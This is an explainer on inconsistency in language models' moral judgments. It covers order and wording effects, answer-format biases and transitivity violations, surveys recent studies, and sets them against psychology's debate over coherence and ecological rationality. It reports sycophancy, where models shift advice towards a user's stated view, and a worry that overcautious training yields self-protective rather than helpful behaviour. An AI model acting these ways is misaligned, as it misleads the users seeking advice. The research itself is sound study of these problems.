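# Can inconsistencies in learned value judgments be removed without losing generalization?

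## What counts as an inconsistent moral judgment, and what is generalization?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, moral questions like whether to report a colleague, whether to lend a brother money again, or who was at fault in a quarrel. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes this everyday moral guidance as a growing use of the models. A model's *moral judgment* is its verdict, score or advice on what is right, wrong or permissible in a described case. Using the term does not imply that the model understands morality.

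These judgments are often unstable. A model can judge the same case differently when the wording, the order of the reasons or the user's apparent opinion changes. Training this instability away could make the model worse at judging new cases, because some of the differences may come from the same learned tendencies that let it judge those cases.

Suppose a user has promised to spend the afternoon helping a friend move house. On the way, the user meets a stranger who needs to get to hospital, and asks a model whether to break the promise and drive the stranger there. The model answers on a scale from 0 (breaking the promise is clearly wrong) to 1 (clearly right). It answers 0.9 when the message gives the reasons for breaking the promise before the reasons against, and 0.4 when the order is reversed. The facts are the same in both messages, but if a rating above 0.5 means the user should drive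 the stranger to hospital, the model's advice depends on the order.

The promise example is invented, but Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. A simulated user described a dilemma, gave one reason for acting and one against, and asked what to do. The researchers then swapped the order of the reasons. The second reason tended to have more influence on the model's answer, the reverse of the promise example, but the problem is the same in either direction.

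### How a model comes to make moral judgments

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a very large body of mostly human text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions a little closer to the actual words. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists web crawling, licensing, human annotation and machine-generated text among the data sources of Anthropic, which develops Claude.

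A model can learn moral judgments from this material even if nobody put moral lessons into it on purpose. In advice columns, court rulings, novels and forum arguments, people often call acts cruel or fair, and a model has to learn which descriptions go with which verdicts to predict such text well. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because humans wrote the text it learned from.

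The second stage, *post-training*, turns the text predictor into an assistant. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the answer they prefer from each pair. A second model learns to predict those preferences as a score, and training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. In a variant called Constitutional AI, a model does much of the comparing, guided by written principles. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) counts these two methods among the leading approaches to value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. It also mentions a more direct approach, in which developers trained a system called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced ethical judgments. The two stages are still in use. Anthropic reports that it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, a September 2026 model, on large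 and diverse datasets and then post-trained it towards the values in the constitution.

This procedure doesn't directly reward consistency. *It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard post-training handles each response independently, which can induce inconsistent outputs. The answers 0.9 and 0.4 would each get a separate score that doesn't depend on the gap between them. *Consistency training* trains a model to agree with itself across related inputs or samples, usually without human-written answers, so the gap becomes part of what training reduces.

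People's moral preferences also shift over time, but alignment methods treat them as fixed targets, as Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) observe in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Some shifts are legitimate changes of mind, and others come from lapses of attention, cognitive biases or other arbitrary factors. A record of which answer someone preferred is not enough to tell these causes apart.

Developers nonetheless want the verdicts to hold in new cases, because no training set can contain every situation that users will bring. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, calls for good judgment in situations that a model's instructions do not explicitly address. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* aims for models "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules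 are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate, while judgment adapts better to new situations. A model with the fixed rule "never break a promise" would return 0 in both versions of the promise case, which is consistent but leaves the stranger without a lift.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

An *inconsistency* is a set of moral verdicts that cannot all be right, or that differ between cases with no morally relevant difference. *SaGE* (2024), which introduced a measure of moral consistency for language models, describes consistency as preserving non-contradictory moral values across different types of situations. This description is broad enough to cover at least four kinds of failure, which need separate treatment because fixing one may not fix the others.

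The gap between 0.9 and 0.4 is an inconsistency *across presentations of the same case*. Like order, wording and the user's stated opinion can produce such a gap. For example, the model rates breaking the promise 0.8 for a user who leans towards going and 0.5 for one who leans against. A shift towards what the user appears to believe or want is *sycophancy*. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested for presentation effects with paraphrases, with multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question, and with translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) builds on findings in psychology that the smell of cinnamon rolls or the level of background noise can affect human moral judgments. The experimenters inserted 60 emotionally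 charged images and stories, all irrelevant to the dilemma, into existing moral tests.

Random variation between runs can look like a presentation effect. Chatbots usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same message sent twice may get two different verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used three repeated runs to measure how often a model's verdict changed when the story had not been edited. If repeated runs of an identical message gave answers anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 on the promise question, we could not attribute a difference within that range to the order of the reasons.

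Inconsistency *across comparisons* needs at least three options. The model ranks driving the stranger (A) above phoning for an ambulance and waiting with the stranger (B), ranks B above keeping the promise and walking on (C), and then ranks C above A. Each judgment might look defensible alone, but no ranking of the three options fits all three judgments. Together they violate *transitivity*, the rule that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. A set of judgments is *coherent* when it obeys formal rules such as transitivity, non-contradiction and the laws of probability.

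A model's stated principle can also contradict its verdict on a particular case. Its answer to a general question may be that preventing serious harm outranks keeping an ordinary promise, while its answer about the stranger is to keep the promise. To identify such conflicts precisely, Nokhiz and colleagues translate a model's answers into modal logic, a formal language with symbols for what is obligatory, permissible and forbidden, and then look for pairs of statements that conflict. For example, "Preventing serious harm is obligatory even at the cost of an ordinary promise" conflicts with "breaking this ordinary promise to prevent this serious harm is forbidden." The result can depend on the translation, because most moral principles have unstated exceptions, and someone who reads the principle as "other things being equal" may find no contradiction.

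Lastly, the model can give different verdicts on *relevantly similar cases*. For example, it might approve of breaking a promise to help a friend move house but disapprove of breaking a promise to help the friend paint a fence. The order effect concerned one case told twice, but these are two cases, so someone has to decide that the difference between them doesn't matter morally. That is easy to decide for moving house and painting a fence. But people will disagree about whether the difference matters between a friend and a brother, or between a stranger who was hurt by accident and one who was driving drunk, and so about whether the model has been inconsistent.

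The other kinds raise the same difficulty, because every test for consistency assumes a list of features that should make no difference. A model shows *invariance* to a feature if its output stays the same when that feature changes, which is desirable only if the feature is irrelevant. Tennant and colleagues give an example in which invariance would be a fault. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee should normally keep the promise, but should turn back if they learn on the way that their child has had a medical emergency. A model that gave the same verdict despite this news would show *over-invariance*, which means failing to change a judgment when a relevant feature changes. In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues argue that even a justified list of irrelevant features may have exceptions. They distinguish six notions of moral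 consistency and defend some departures from each.

### Validity, generalization and robustness

*Validity* is how well a judgment matches the right answer, or the best available stand-in for it, such as the considered verdict of a panel of people. It is separate from stability. Suppose a careful panel rates the promise case 0.8. The model's ratings of 0.9 and 0.4 are then off by 0.1 and 0.4, an average error of 0.25. Training could make the ratings consistent by moving both to 0.9 (error 0.1), to the midpoint of 0.65 (error 0.15), or to 0.4 (error 0.4). The last option removes the inconsistency but raises the average error from 0.25 to 0.4.

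People dispute which moral judgments are correct, which is one reason researchers often measure consistency instead. Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree and compared a model's verdicts with one another, deliberately not grading any of them as correct. They justify this by analogy with arithmetic. If a system answers 4 to 3+1 and 5 to 1+3, an observer knows it has made an error without seeing its working. The analogy holds for detecting an error, but it doesn't help determine which of two moral verdicts is mistaken.

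*Generalization* is how well a model judges cases unlike those it was trained on. For example, a model trained on promises between friends could be tested with a question about a nurse who must break a patient's confidence to protect someone else. Statisticians often use the word for new cases of the same kind as the training data, which is an easier test. *Robustness* is how well good behaviour survives changed, unusual or hostile inputs, such as a question about promises with spelling mistakes, or a user who spends ten messages pressing for the opposite answer. The two overlap, since a strange input is often also unlike the training data, but a model might resist every kind of pressure about promises and still judge questions of confidentiality poorly.

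How a learner generalizes depends on more than its training data. Suppose every approved broken promise in a training set involved a medical emergency, and every message describing one opened with the emergency. One learner might infer that emergencies excuse broken promises, and another that the reason stated first wins. Both rules fit the data, but they disagree about a message that mentions the emergency last. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever leads it to prefer one way of extending its data to new cases over another. Every learner needs one, because examples alone do not determine what to conclude about a case outside them. Askell and colleagues worry about how a model might extend its training to new cases if a developer taught it always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this does not serve the person. The model might generalize to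 being the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the user's needs.

### Two other meanings of "bias"

Psychologists and statisticians also use the word "bias", but in different senses. A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure of judgment from a chosen norm of reasoning. The promise model has a cognitive bias relative to the norm that the order of reasons should not matter. This bias may have come from a *heuristic*, a simple rule of judgment that ignores part of the available information, such as "go with the first reason". Whether that is a defect depends on the standard. According to the view called *ecological rationality*, a way of judging is rational if it succeeds in the environment where it is used, and "go with the first reason" might do rather well among users who habitually put their most important reason first.

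*Statistical bias* is the gap between a learner's average prediction, taken over many possible training sets, and the truth. Suppose a developer trains the promise model a hundred times, each time on a different sample of the same kind of data. The true rating is 0.8, but the hundred ratings average 0.9 when the supporting reasons come first and 0.4 when they come last. The statistical bias is then +0.1 for the first message and −0.4 for the second. *Variance* is how much a prediction varies across these training sets, which here is the spread of each message's hundred ratings around their average.

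Inconsistency is different from variance. If all hundred models returned exactly 0.9 for one message and 0.4 for the other, the variance would be zero, but every model would be inconsistent. Inconsistency is more closely related to statistical bias. Both messages describe the same case, which has one right answer, so two different averages cannot both be correct. An order effect that survives retraining therefore implies statistical bias on at least one of the messages. A biased learner can still be consistent, as it would be if it returned 0.3 every time. Since statistical bias and variance both add to a learner's expected squared error, a learner can sometimes reduce this error by accepting more bias in exchange for less variance.

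### The question about removing inconsistencies

The question, then, is whether removing one identified inconsistency, such as the order effect, makes a model's verdicts on unfamiliar cases better, worse or no different. To test this, researchers can train a copy of the model until the effect is gone, give both versions cases unlike any in the training, and compare their verdicts with the best available stand-in for the right answers. A fair comparison also needs a second copy given an equal amount of other training, because further training of any kind can change a model's judgments.

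Each outcome is possible in principle. The copy may have learned to consider how badly the stranger is hurt, in which case its advice to the nurse could improve as well. It may have learned only that order is irrelevant in stories about promises, in which case its advice to the nurse would stay the same. Or it may have become consistent in the easiest way, by rating every case 0.65.

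## How inconsistent are the moral judgments of current models?

Published rates of inconsistency range from near zero to well over half of a model's answers, depending on the model, the cases and what the researchers vary. The most detailed evidence about moral advice in conversation comes from Tennant and colleagues, who ran 48,000 simulated conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro.

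### Advice in conversation

The conversations covered 200 dilemmas, half from everyday life and half about choices that an AI agent might face. In one, the user has a small budget for a charity event and asks whether to buy cheap supplies that come from sweatshops. Each model responded to 60 versions of every dilemma. The versions differed in whether the reason for acting came before or after the reason against, whether the two reasons came in one message or two, and whether the user leaned towards acting, leaned against it or stated no view. Some also added a remark, relevant or irrelevant, in ordinary type or capitals. Every conversation ended with the user asking what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the model's final reply from −1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

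Reversing the order of the reasons switched the advice between acting and not acting in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Spreading the reasons over two messages instead of one switched it in 10% to 24%. A user's stated view moved the ratings of GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models towards that view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale, but had no significant effect on Claude. In single cases, the user's view moved the rating by as much as 1.5 points. We can't directly compare the effect of the user's view with the other two, because it is measured as an average change in rating and they are measured by how often the advice switched.

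All four models leaned towards the second reason when the user gave the reasons in separate messages. When both reasons came in one message, no model's average ratings differed significantly between the two orders. But the order may still have changed some individual verdicts, because a switch towards acting in one case and a switch away from it in another cancel out in an average.

A model could pass all of these tests by never changing its ratings, so Tennant and colleagues also added new information to some conversations. Irrelevant small talk about the weather moved the average rating by less than 0.03 points. For the relevant information, a separate model wrote a new constraint that counted against the advice given so far. For example, a guest asks whether to expose a resort that exploits local people, and Claude advises doing so. The guest, who is leaving in two hours, then reports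 that armed guards search every departing guest's devices. The models were not just rigid, because in the everyday dilemmas such facts moved ratings by up to 0.66 points in the expected direction. That is several times the average effect of the user's opinion.

Claude's judgments moved least, by up to 0.4 points in the everyday dilemmas. In the AI-agent dilemmas, they moved only 0.15 points towards acting when the new fact favoured acting. This could be over-invariance, but a small change is not always a fault. In the resort conversation, Claude told the guest to stay safe, memorize the details and report the resort from home, since the guards were a reason to delay the report but not to abandon it. The model-written facts in the control also cover a narrow range, mostly time limits and physical obstacles.

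### Contradictory answers

Nokhiz and colleagues looked for contradictions between a model's answers to related questions. They wrote four scenarios, one of them about a woman with dementia who wakes each morning asking for her dead husband. For each scenario they wrote three questions in terms of duties, three in terms of outcomes and three in terms of character. They put all 36 questions to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, three small models that anyone can download and run. Human annotators and AI agents built on Gemini translated the answers into modal logic, and the researchers compared every pair of answers within each group of three.

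The headline contradiction rate of 78% comes from the duty-based questions about the woman with dementia. Each of the three models gave three answers, which form three pairs per model, and 7 of the 9 pairs conflicted. Across all scenarios and kinds of question, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%. Because each model has only three pairs for each kind of question in a scenario, a single conflict raises its rate there by 33 percentage points.

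The published examples also suggest that some of the conflicts are not contradictory verdicts. One question asked whether it is right to lie to the woman in violation of a universal duty. Another asked whether it is right to tell her the truth out of rigid adherence to a rule. These are opposite acts, so a consistent model could answer no to one question and yes to the other. Llama answered that both choices depend on weighing honesty against the woman's wellbeing. The researchers counted a conflict because one formula tied moral correctness to motives and consequences, and the other to an obligation to weigh honesty against harm.

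In a second example, one of Llama's answers was that funding a city's smaller libraries is "morally correct", and another was that favouring the busy ones could be justifiable. These answers are compatible as worded, but the translation changed "morally correct" to "obligatory", which rules out favouring the busy libraries.

### Unstable rankings

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's choices fit any ranking. The model saw short descriptions of two acts, each violating a different one of seven principles (physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity), and was asked to answer "1" or "2" to say which act was worse. Seven principles give 21 pairs. The researchers sorted existing descriptions into six groups by severity and presented the pairs in each group in both orders, which gave 60 sets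 of 21 choices across five models. They read off the probability that the model gave to each number rather than sampling answers.

Suppose a model picks A as worse than B with probability 0.7, B as worse than C with probability 0.6, and A as worse than C with probability 0.8. The ranking A, B, C (worst first) fits because, in every pair, the model picks the higher-ranked act as worse more than half the time. If the last probability were 0.4, no ranking would fit. By this standard, 36 of the 60 sets fitted a ranking. A model that answered by tossing a coin would fit a ranking in about one set in 400, so the choices have structure. But the structure is weak, because only 8 sets fitted a ranking when the model had to pick the higher-ranked act as worse with a probability of at least 0.9.

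Variable choices could also come from a model that draws on several different rankings. That would limit which choice probabilities are possible. For example, if the model always judges A worse than B, and B worse than C, then every ranking in the mixture treats A as worse than C, so the model should never judge C worse than A. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings.

In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking or where the choices broke transitivity. A ranking of seven items changes as soon as two neighbours swap places, so most individual choices may have stayed the same. But some changes were large. In one set, reversing the order moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad for xAI's Grok.

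When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets, most of this instability disappeared. Four of the five models appeared to share almost the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. Wasson and colleagues call this an artifact. But averaging over both orders is a standard way to cancel an order effect, so the average may be a fair estimate of how much the content of the acts affects a model's choices, even though it is a poor predictor of what the model will answer on one occasion.

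### Earlier studies and answer formats

Earlier studies reached conflicting results. In 2024, Moore and colleagues tested GPT-4o and several large open models on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. The models were at least as consistent as 165 human participants across paraphrases and across related questions on a topic. The models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

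*From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) found that models' preferences shifted with the number of options. The study used 1,079 dilemmas generated by GPT-4o, each with six possible actions, and offered the actions singly, in pairs, in threes and all together. GPT-4o rarely picked the action that honoured sanctity from a longer list, but often agreed with it when it stood alone. This need not be inconsistent, since someone can approve of one action and still prefer another. Llama 3 70B often picked the action that respected authority from a list but rejected it when it stood alone. This is harder to reconcile, although an unacceptable action can still be the best on a bad list.

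Changes in formatting had the largest effects. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53% of Llama 2 7B's answers and 20% of those from the larger and newer Llama 3.1 70B. A bias towards one label can look like a moral value. In an earlier study's dataset, about three quarters of the options that spared pets over humans appeared as "Case 1", so a model that tended to answer "Case 1" seemed to prefer pets.

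Newer models still have biases of this kind, but researchers can now measure them separately. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, in 1.35 million trials. The models answered questions about 20 well-known dilemmas in two forms, "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". A model that answers no to both might have a bias toward the word "no", toward the position of "no" among the options, or toward rejecting whatever the question proposes. To distinguish these biases, Huang independently varied the question, the order of the options and their labels, and measured each bias on a scale from −1 to 1.

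Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest overall shift, −0.91, of which −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 a pull towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no overall shift (−0.08), but it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict when the labels A and B replaced yes and no. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias. Some of the small biases could be due to chance, since Huang tested for many, but the large ones described here are not.

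Much of this bias seems to come from the answer format. When the models stated their decisions in their own words, those decisions agreed well with separate numerical ratings of the same dilemmas (a median correlation of 0.87). Wasson and colleagues measured rankings from answers of a single "1" or "2", given without any reasoning beforehand, so their results may overstate how unstable longer answers are.

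### Chance, close calls and model judges

Random variation accounts for part of these numbers. Tennant and colleagues minimized the randomness of the models' word choice and used one random seed per model. Hosted models can still vary slightly on identical input, so some of the 13% to 22% of switches may be unrelated to order. But chance would favour the first reason as often as the second, so it can't explain the consistent lean towards the second. Oh and Demberg let their models choose words partly at random, so some answers would probably have changed even with the same prompt.

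Inconsistency rates are also higher on close calls. Huang models the probability that a model endorses an act as σ((θ ± m)/s), where θ is how strongly the model favours the act, m is the pull of the answer format, s is how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing as θ rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The sign before m depends on the question's format. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), it endorses the act 73% of the time in one format and 27% in the other. If it strongly favours the act (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. The same pull therefore produces much more inconsistency when the model is undecided.

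Tennant and colleagues chose balanced dilemmas, so their switching rates probably overstate how often order would change the answer to an ordinary moral question. They also count a move from "do part of it" to "leave part of it out" the same as a move from "do it now" to "absolutely do not". Still, people are likely to ask for advice precisely when a case is close, and a model could tell them it is close instead of recommending whichever side came last.

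Model judges add their own errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings matched human ratings exactly 86% of the time, while two human raters matched each other 94% of the time. When a reply is near the middle of the scale, a small rating error can look like a switch. Judges seem most reliable when they only have to identify a decision. In Huang's free-text test, two judges from different model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies and never assigned opposite decisions. But in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), two model judges differed widely in how often they flagged replies for accepting the user's framing.

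Finally, the prompts that researchers compare may not be morally equivalent. When Tennant's simulated user gives the reasons in two messages, the model replies to the first before it sees the second. A user who answers advice with a reason against it may be showing that this reason matters to them, and a good adviser might take that into account. Huang's test has a similar problem because it treats approving and opposing as opposites. Someone who is nearly undecided could honestly answer no to both questions, and the test would count this as a bias towards "no".

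### Does inconsistency fall as models improve?

Jotautaitė and colleagues predicted that models would become more morally coherent over time. Larger, later models do seem less sensitive to labels and punctuation than the small models of 2023. When Oh and Demberg reworded the final instruction as a question, 69% of Llama 2 7B's answers changed, compared with only 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's.

There is no such clear trend for the other kinds of inconsistency. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice with the order of the reasons more often than any other model in Tennant's test, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro moved furthest towards the user's opinion on average. Among Huang's ten models, neither release date nor size predicted which biases a model had or how large they were. Comparing percentages across studies can't establish a trend, because the studies used different cases and counted different things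 as a change. That would require running the same test on successive models. Developers have already released newer models than any of these.

Reasoning before answering helps with some biases and not others. It moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall shift 0.70 points closer to zero, and at maximum reasoning all of Claude Opus 5's measured biases were small. GPT-5.6-Luna's bias towards the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the effect of an option's position but left the effect of the answer word in place. By contrast, *ABHBench* (2026), a test of moral decisions, found significant order effects only in OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini, at rates of 9.6% and 8.9%.

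## Can a judgment that breaks the rules of logic still be a good one?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether this kind of inconsistency is a fault in people. Researchers in the *heuristics-and-biases programme*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman started in the 1970s, compare human judgment with the rules of logic, probability and decision theory, and treat systematic violations as errors. Gerd Gigerenzer and other defenders of ecological rationality reply that a judgment that breaks those rules can still be good if it works well where people use it. If that is also true of moral judgment, some of a model's inconsistencies may be worth keeping.

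### One effect, two readings

The best-known example is a *framing effect*, in which people choose differently when the same options are described differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine an outbreak expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between programme A, which would save 200 people, and programme B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. A second group chose between programme C, under which 400 people would die, and programme D, which had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose D. But A is equivalent to C, and B to D. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen the certain outcome in the first version and the gamble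 in the second.

Tversky and Kahneman regard this as an error and compare it to seeing the relative heights of two mountains change as the observer moves. In their explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further life saved or lost makes less difference than the one before. Suppose the felt value of a number of lives is its square root. People are then cautious about gains, because saving 200 people for certain is worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only 8.2. They take more risks with losses, because a certain loss of 400 is worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3.

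The other reading is that people are drawing a sensible conclusion from the speaker's choice of words. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, discuss a medical treatment whose results a doctor can report as either survival or mortality. A doctor who says that 90 of 100 patients survive may be implying that this is better than usual, while one who says that 10 of 100 die may be giving a warning. The two statements are logically equivalent, but a patient who reacts to them differently may have correctly guessed what the doctor thinks.

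The disease problem allows a similar inference. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" could mean at least 400. On that reading, A is better than B on average and C is worse than D, so someone who chooses A in one version and D in the other is consistent.

Whether a speaker's wording is good evidence about the options depends on why the speaker chose it. When an experimenter assigns the wording at random, it carries no information about the options, and a participant who reads something into it makes a mistake. The same habit may help that participant when talking to a doctor. Similarly, users may show a model what matters to them by how they order their reasons, but a researcher who shuffles the reasons removes that information from the test.

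### Coherence and correspondence

The two camps apply different standards, coherence and correspondence. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence – correspondence distinction*, traces this distinction to the psychologist Kenneth Hammond. Hammond originally used *correspondence* to mean a form of validity, the match between a judgment and the fact it is about.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, use beliefs about AIDS to show that an incoherent judgment can be more accurate than a coherent one. Someone who puts the probability that HIV causes AIDS at 1%, and the probability that it does not at 99%, is coherent because the numbers add up to 100%. Someone who answers 99.9% and 1% is incoherent, but is much closer to the truth and more likely to support effective treatment. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that some 330,000 people died because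 a South African government with beliefs like the first person's failed to provide treatment in time.

The example shows that coherence isn't enough for good judgment, and that a slightly incoherent person can do better than a coherent one. It doesn't show that the incoherence helps, because if the second person changed the 1% to 0.1%, the two beliefs would be coherent and no less accurate about the cause of AIDS.

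### Does incoherence cost anything?

Arkes and colleagues argue against coherence as a universal standard. Their first claim is that there is little evidence that incoherence is harmful. The classic argument that it must be harmful is the *money pump*. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a little to swap any option for one they like better. Starting with A, they pay to swap it for C, then C for B, and then B for A. They now have A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat.

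This shows that a person with such preferences could lose money indefinitely, but Arkes and colleagues found 107 articles on the subject and none documented a real person who had. They also looked at *preference reversals*, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether the reversals cost people anything. In one of these, trades that exploited the inconsistency halved an initial reversal rate of 33% within three rounds and brought it below 5% after nine. In another, one group's reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions.

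These experiments are weaker evidence for ecological rationality than they might seem. People stopped reversing their preferences because the reversals were losing them money, so the inconsistency did harm them, although only temporarily. This kind of learning also requires feedback about the harm. If a model rates the promise case 0.9 for one user and 0.4 for another, neither user is likely to see the other's answer, and the model receives no signal that anything went wrong.

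Tversky and Kahneman also report a framing effect that leaves people worse off whatever happens. They asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair of choices gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either event. Only 3% chose it. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all chose the better one. A modified version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern.

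A reviewer suggested to Arkes and colleagues that finance might offer further examples, since analysts make a living by looking for other investors' mistakes. They replied that such mistakes need not violate a rule of coherence. They cite a finding that stock returns vary with the weather, which may be costly for some investors but breaks none of the formal rules they consider. A broader definition would also count judgments as inconsistent when they differ although nothing relevant does. If investors value the same company more highly on a sunny day, and the sun has no bearing on its profits, their judgments are inconsistent in this sense, and the inconsistency may lose some of them money.

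There is little direct evidence on whether coherent beliefs are more accurate. Arkes and colleagues know of only one study that tested this for beliefs about an important decision. In that study, 125 academics, almost all economists, gave probability estimates about a screening test for prostate cancer, and the researchers checked whether the estimates fitted together and whether they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between coherence and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In a separate experiment with more than 800 people, those who violated standard rules of consistent choice earned more on average than those who obeyed them. Arkes and colleagues warn that inconsistency could still be harmful, even though evidence of harm is lacking.

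### Good rules that produce inconsistent choices

They next argue that a sensible rule can produce choices that look incoherent, using an example adapted from the economist Amartya Sen. A fruit basket reaches a dinner guest with one apple left, and the guest politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. This breaks a standard principle of choice, which says that adding an option should not reverse someone's preference between the existing options. But the guest follows the same rule in both cases, which is to leave the last item for others.

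A defender of coherence can answer that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, so the guest's choices never conflicted. But this defense depends on a judgment that being the last apple is morally relevant. Sen concludes that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something beyond the choices, such as the chooser's goals or values.

Even transitivity can conflict with survival. Arkes and colleagues describe a mathematical model of an animal choosing between winter feeding sites that differ in how much food they offer and how likely a predator is to strike. When its energy reserves are in a middle range, the animal does best by preferring site B to A, C to B, and A to C.

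People's reasoning can also depend on whose side they are on. In one experiment, participants had to check records for violations of the rule that anyone who works at the weekend gets a day off. Logically, the rule is violated only when someone works at the weekend and gets no day off. Participants in the role of employee mostly checked the records that could reveal such a case. Most of those in the role of employer instead looked for people who had taken a day off without working the weekend. The records they checked could not reveal a violation of the rule as stated, but could reveal an employee who was cheating them. This was good reasoning if the task was to protect the employer, but not if it was to test the rule.

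None of these examples closely resembles an order effect in a moral verdict. The dinner guest responds to a real difference between two situations, but reordering the reasons in a message creates no such difference unless the listener can infer something from their order.

### Limits on how coherent anyone can be

Arkes and colleagues also argue that full coherence is often unattainable. Checking *n* beliefs for contradictions two at a time takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. Someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances has 3,000 beliefs and would need 4,498,500 comparisons. At one second each, these would take about 156 eight-hour days, not the more than six years that Arkes and colleagues calculate. A computer could do them quickly. The more serious obstacle is that three or more beliefs can conflict even when every pair is compatible, and the number of possible combinations doubles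 with each added belief. For some networks of probabilistic beliefs, no known method can check consistency efficiently in every case.

That is a good reason not to demand complete coherence from a person or a model, but it doesn't justify leaving a known inconsistency alone, because checking whether a verdict depends on the order of two reasons takes only two messages, or somewhat more to allow for chance.

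Conflicting goals are another limit. A Virginia doctor followed the medical evidence and discussed the pros and cons of prostate screening with a patient, who declined the test and later died of prostate cancer. The family sued, and a court held the doctor's residency programme liable for a million dollars. The doctor then began recommending screening to every male patient, which protected against lawsuits but went against the doctor's own view of good medicine. A doctor can't always serve both goals, but could decide how much weight each deserves and apply those weights the same way to every patient, so a conflict of goals doesn't by itself justify different verdicts on the same case.

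Arkes and colleagues accept that coherence matters where it serves a further purpose, such as equal treatment in court. In an experiment with two realistic rape cases, 45% of legal professionals voted to convict when the DNA evidence was given as conditional probabilities, compared with 32% when it was given as counts of people. The format affected accuracy as well as fairness, since counts raised the share who correctly estimated the probability that the DNA was the defendant's from 13% to 68%. A similar concern applies to a model that advises many people, because two users with the same problem have a claim to the same advice.

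### Small worlds and large ones

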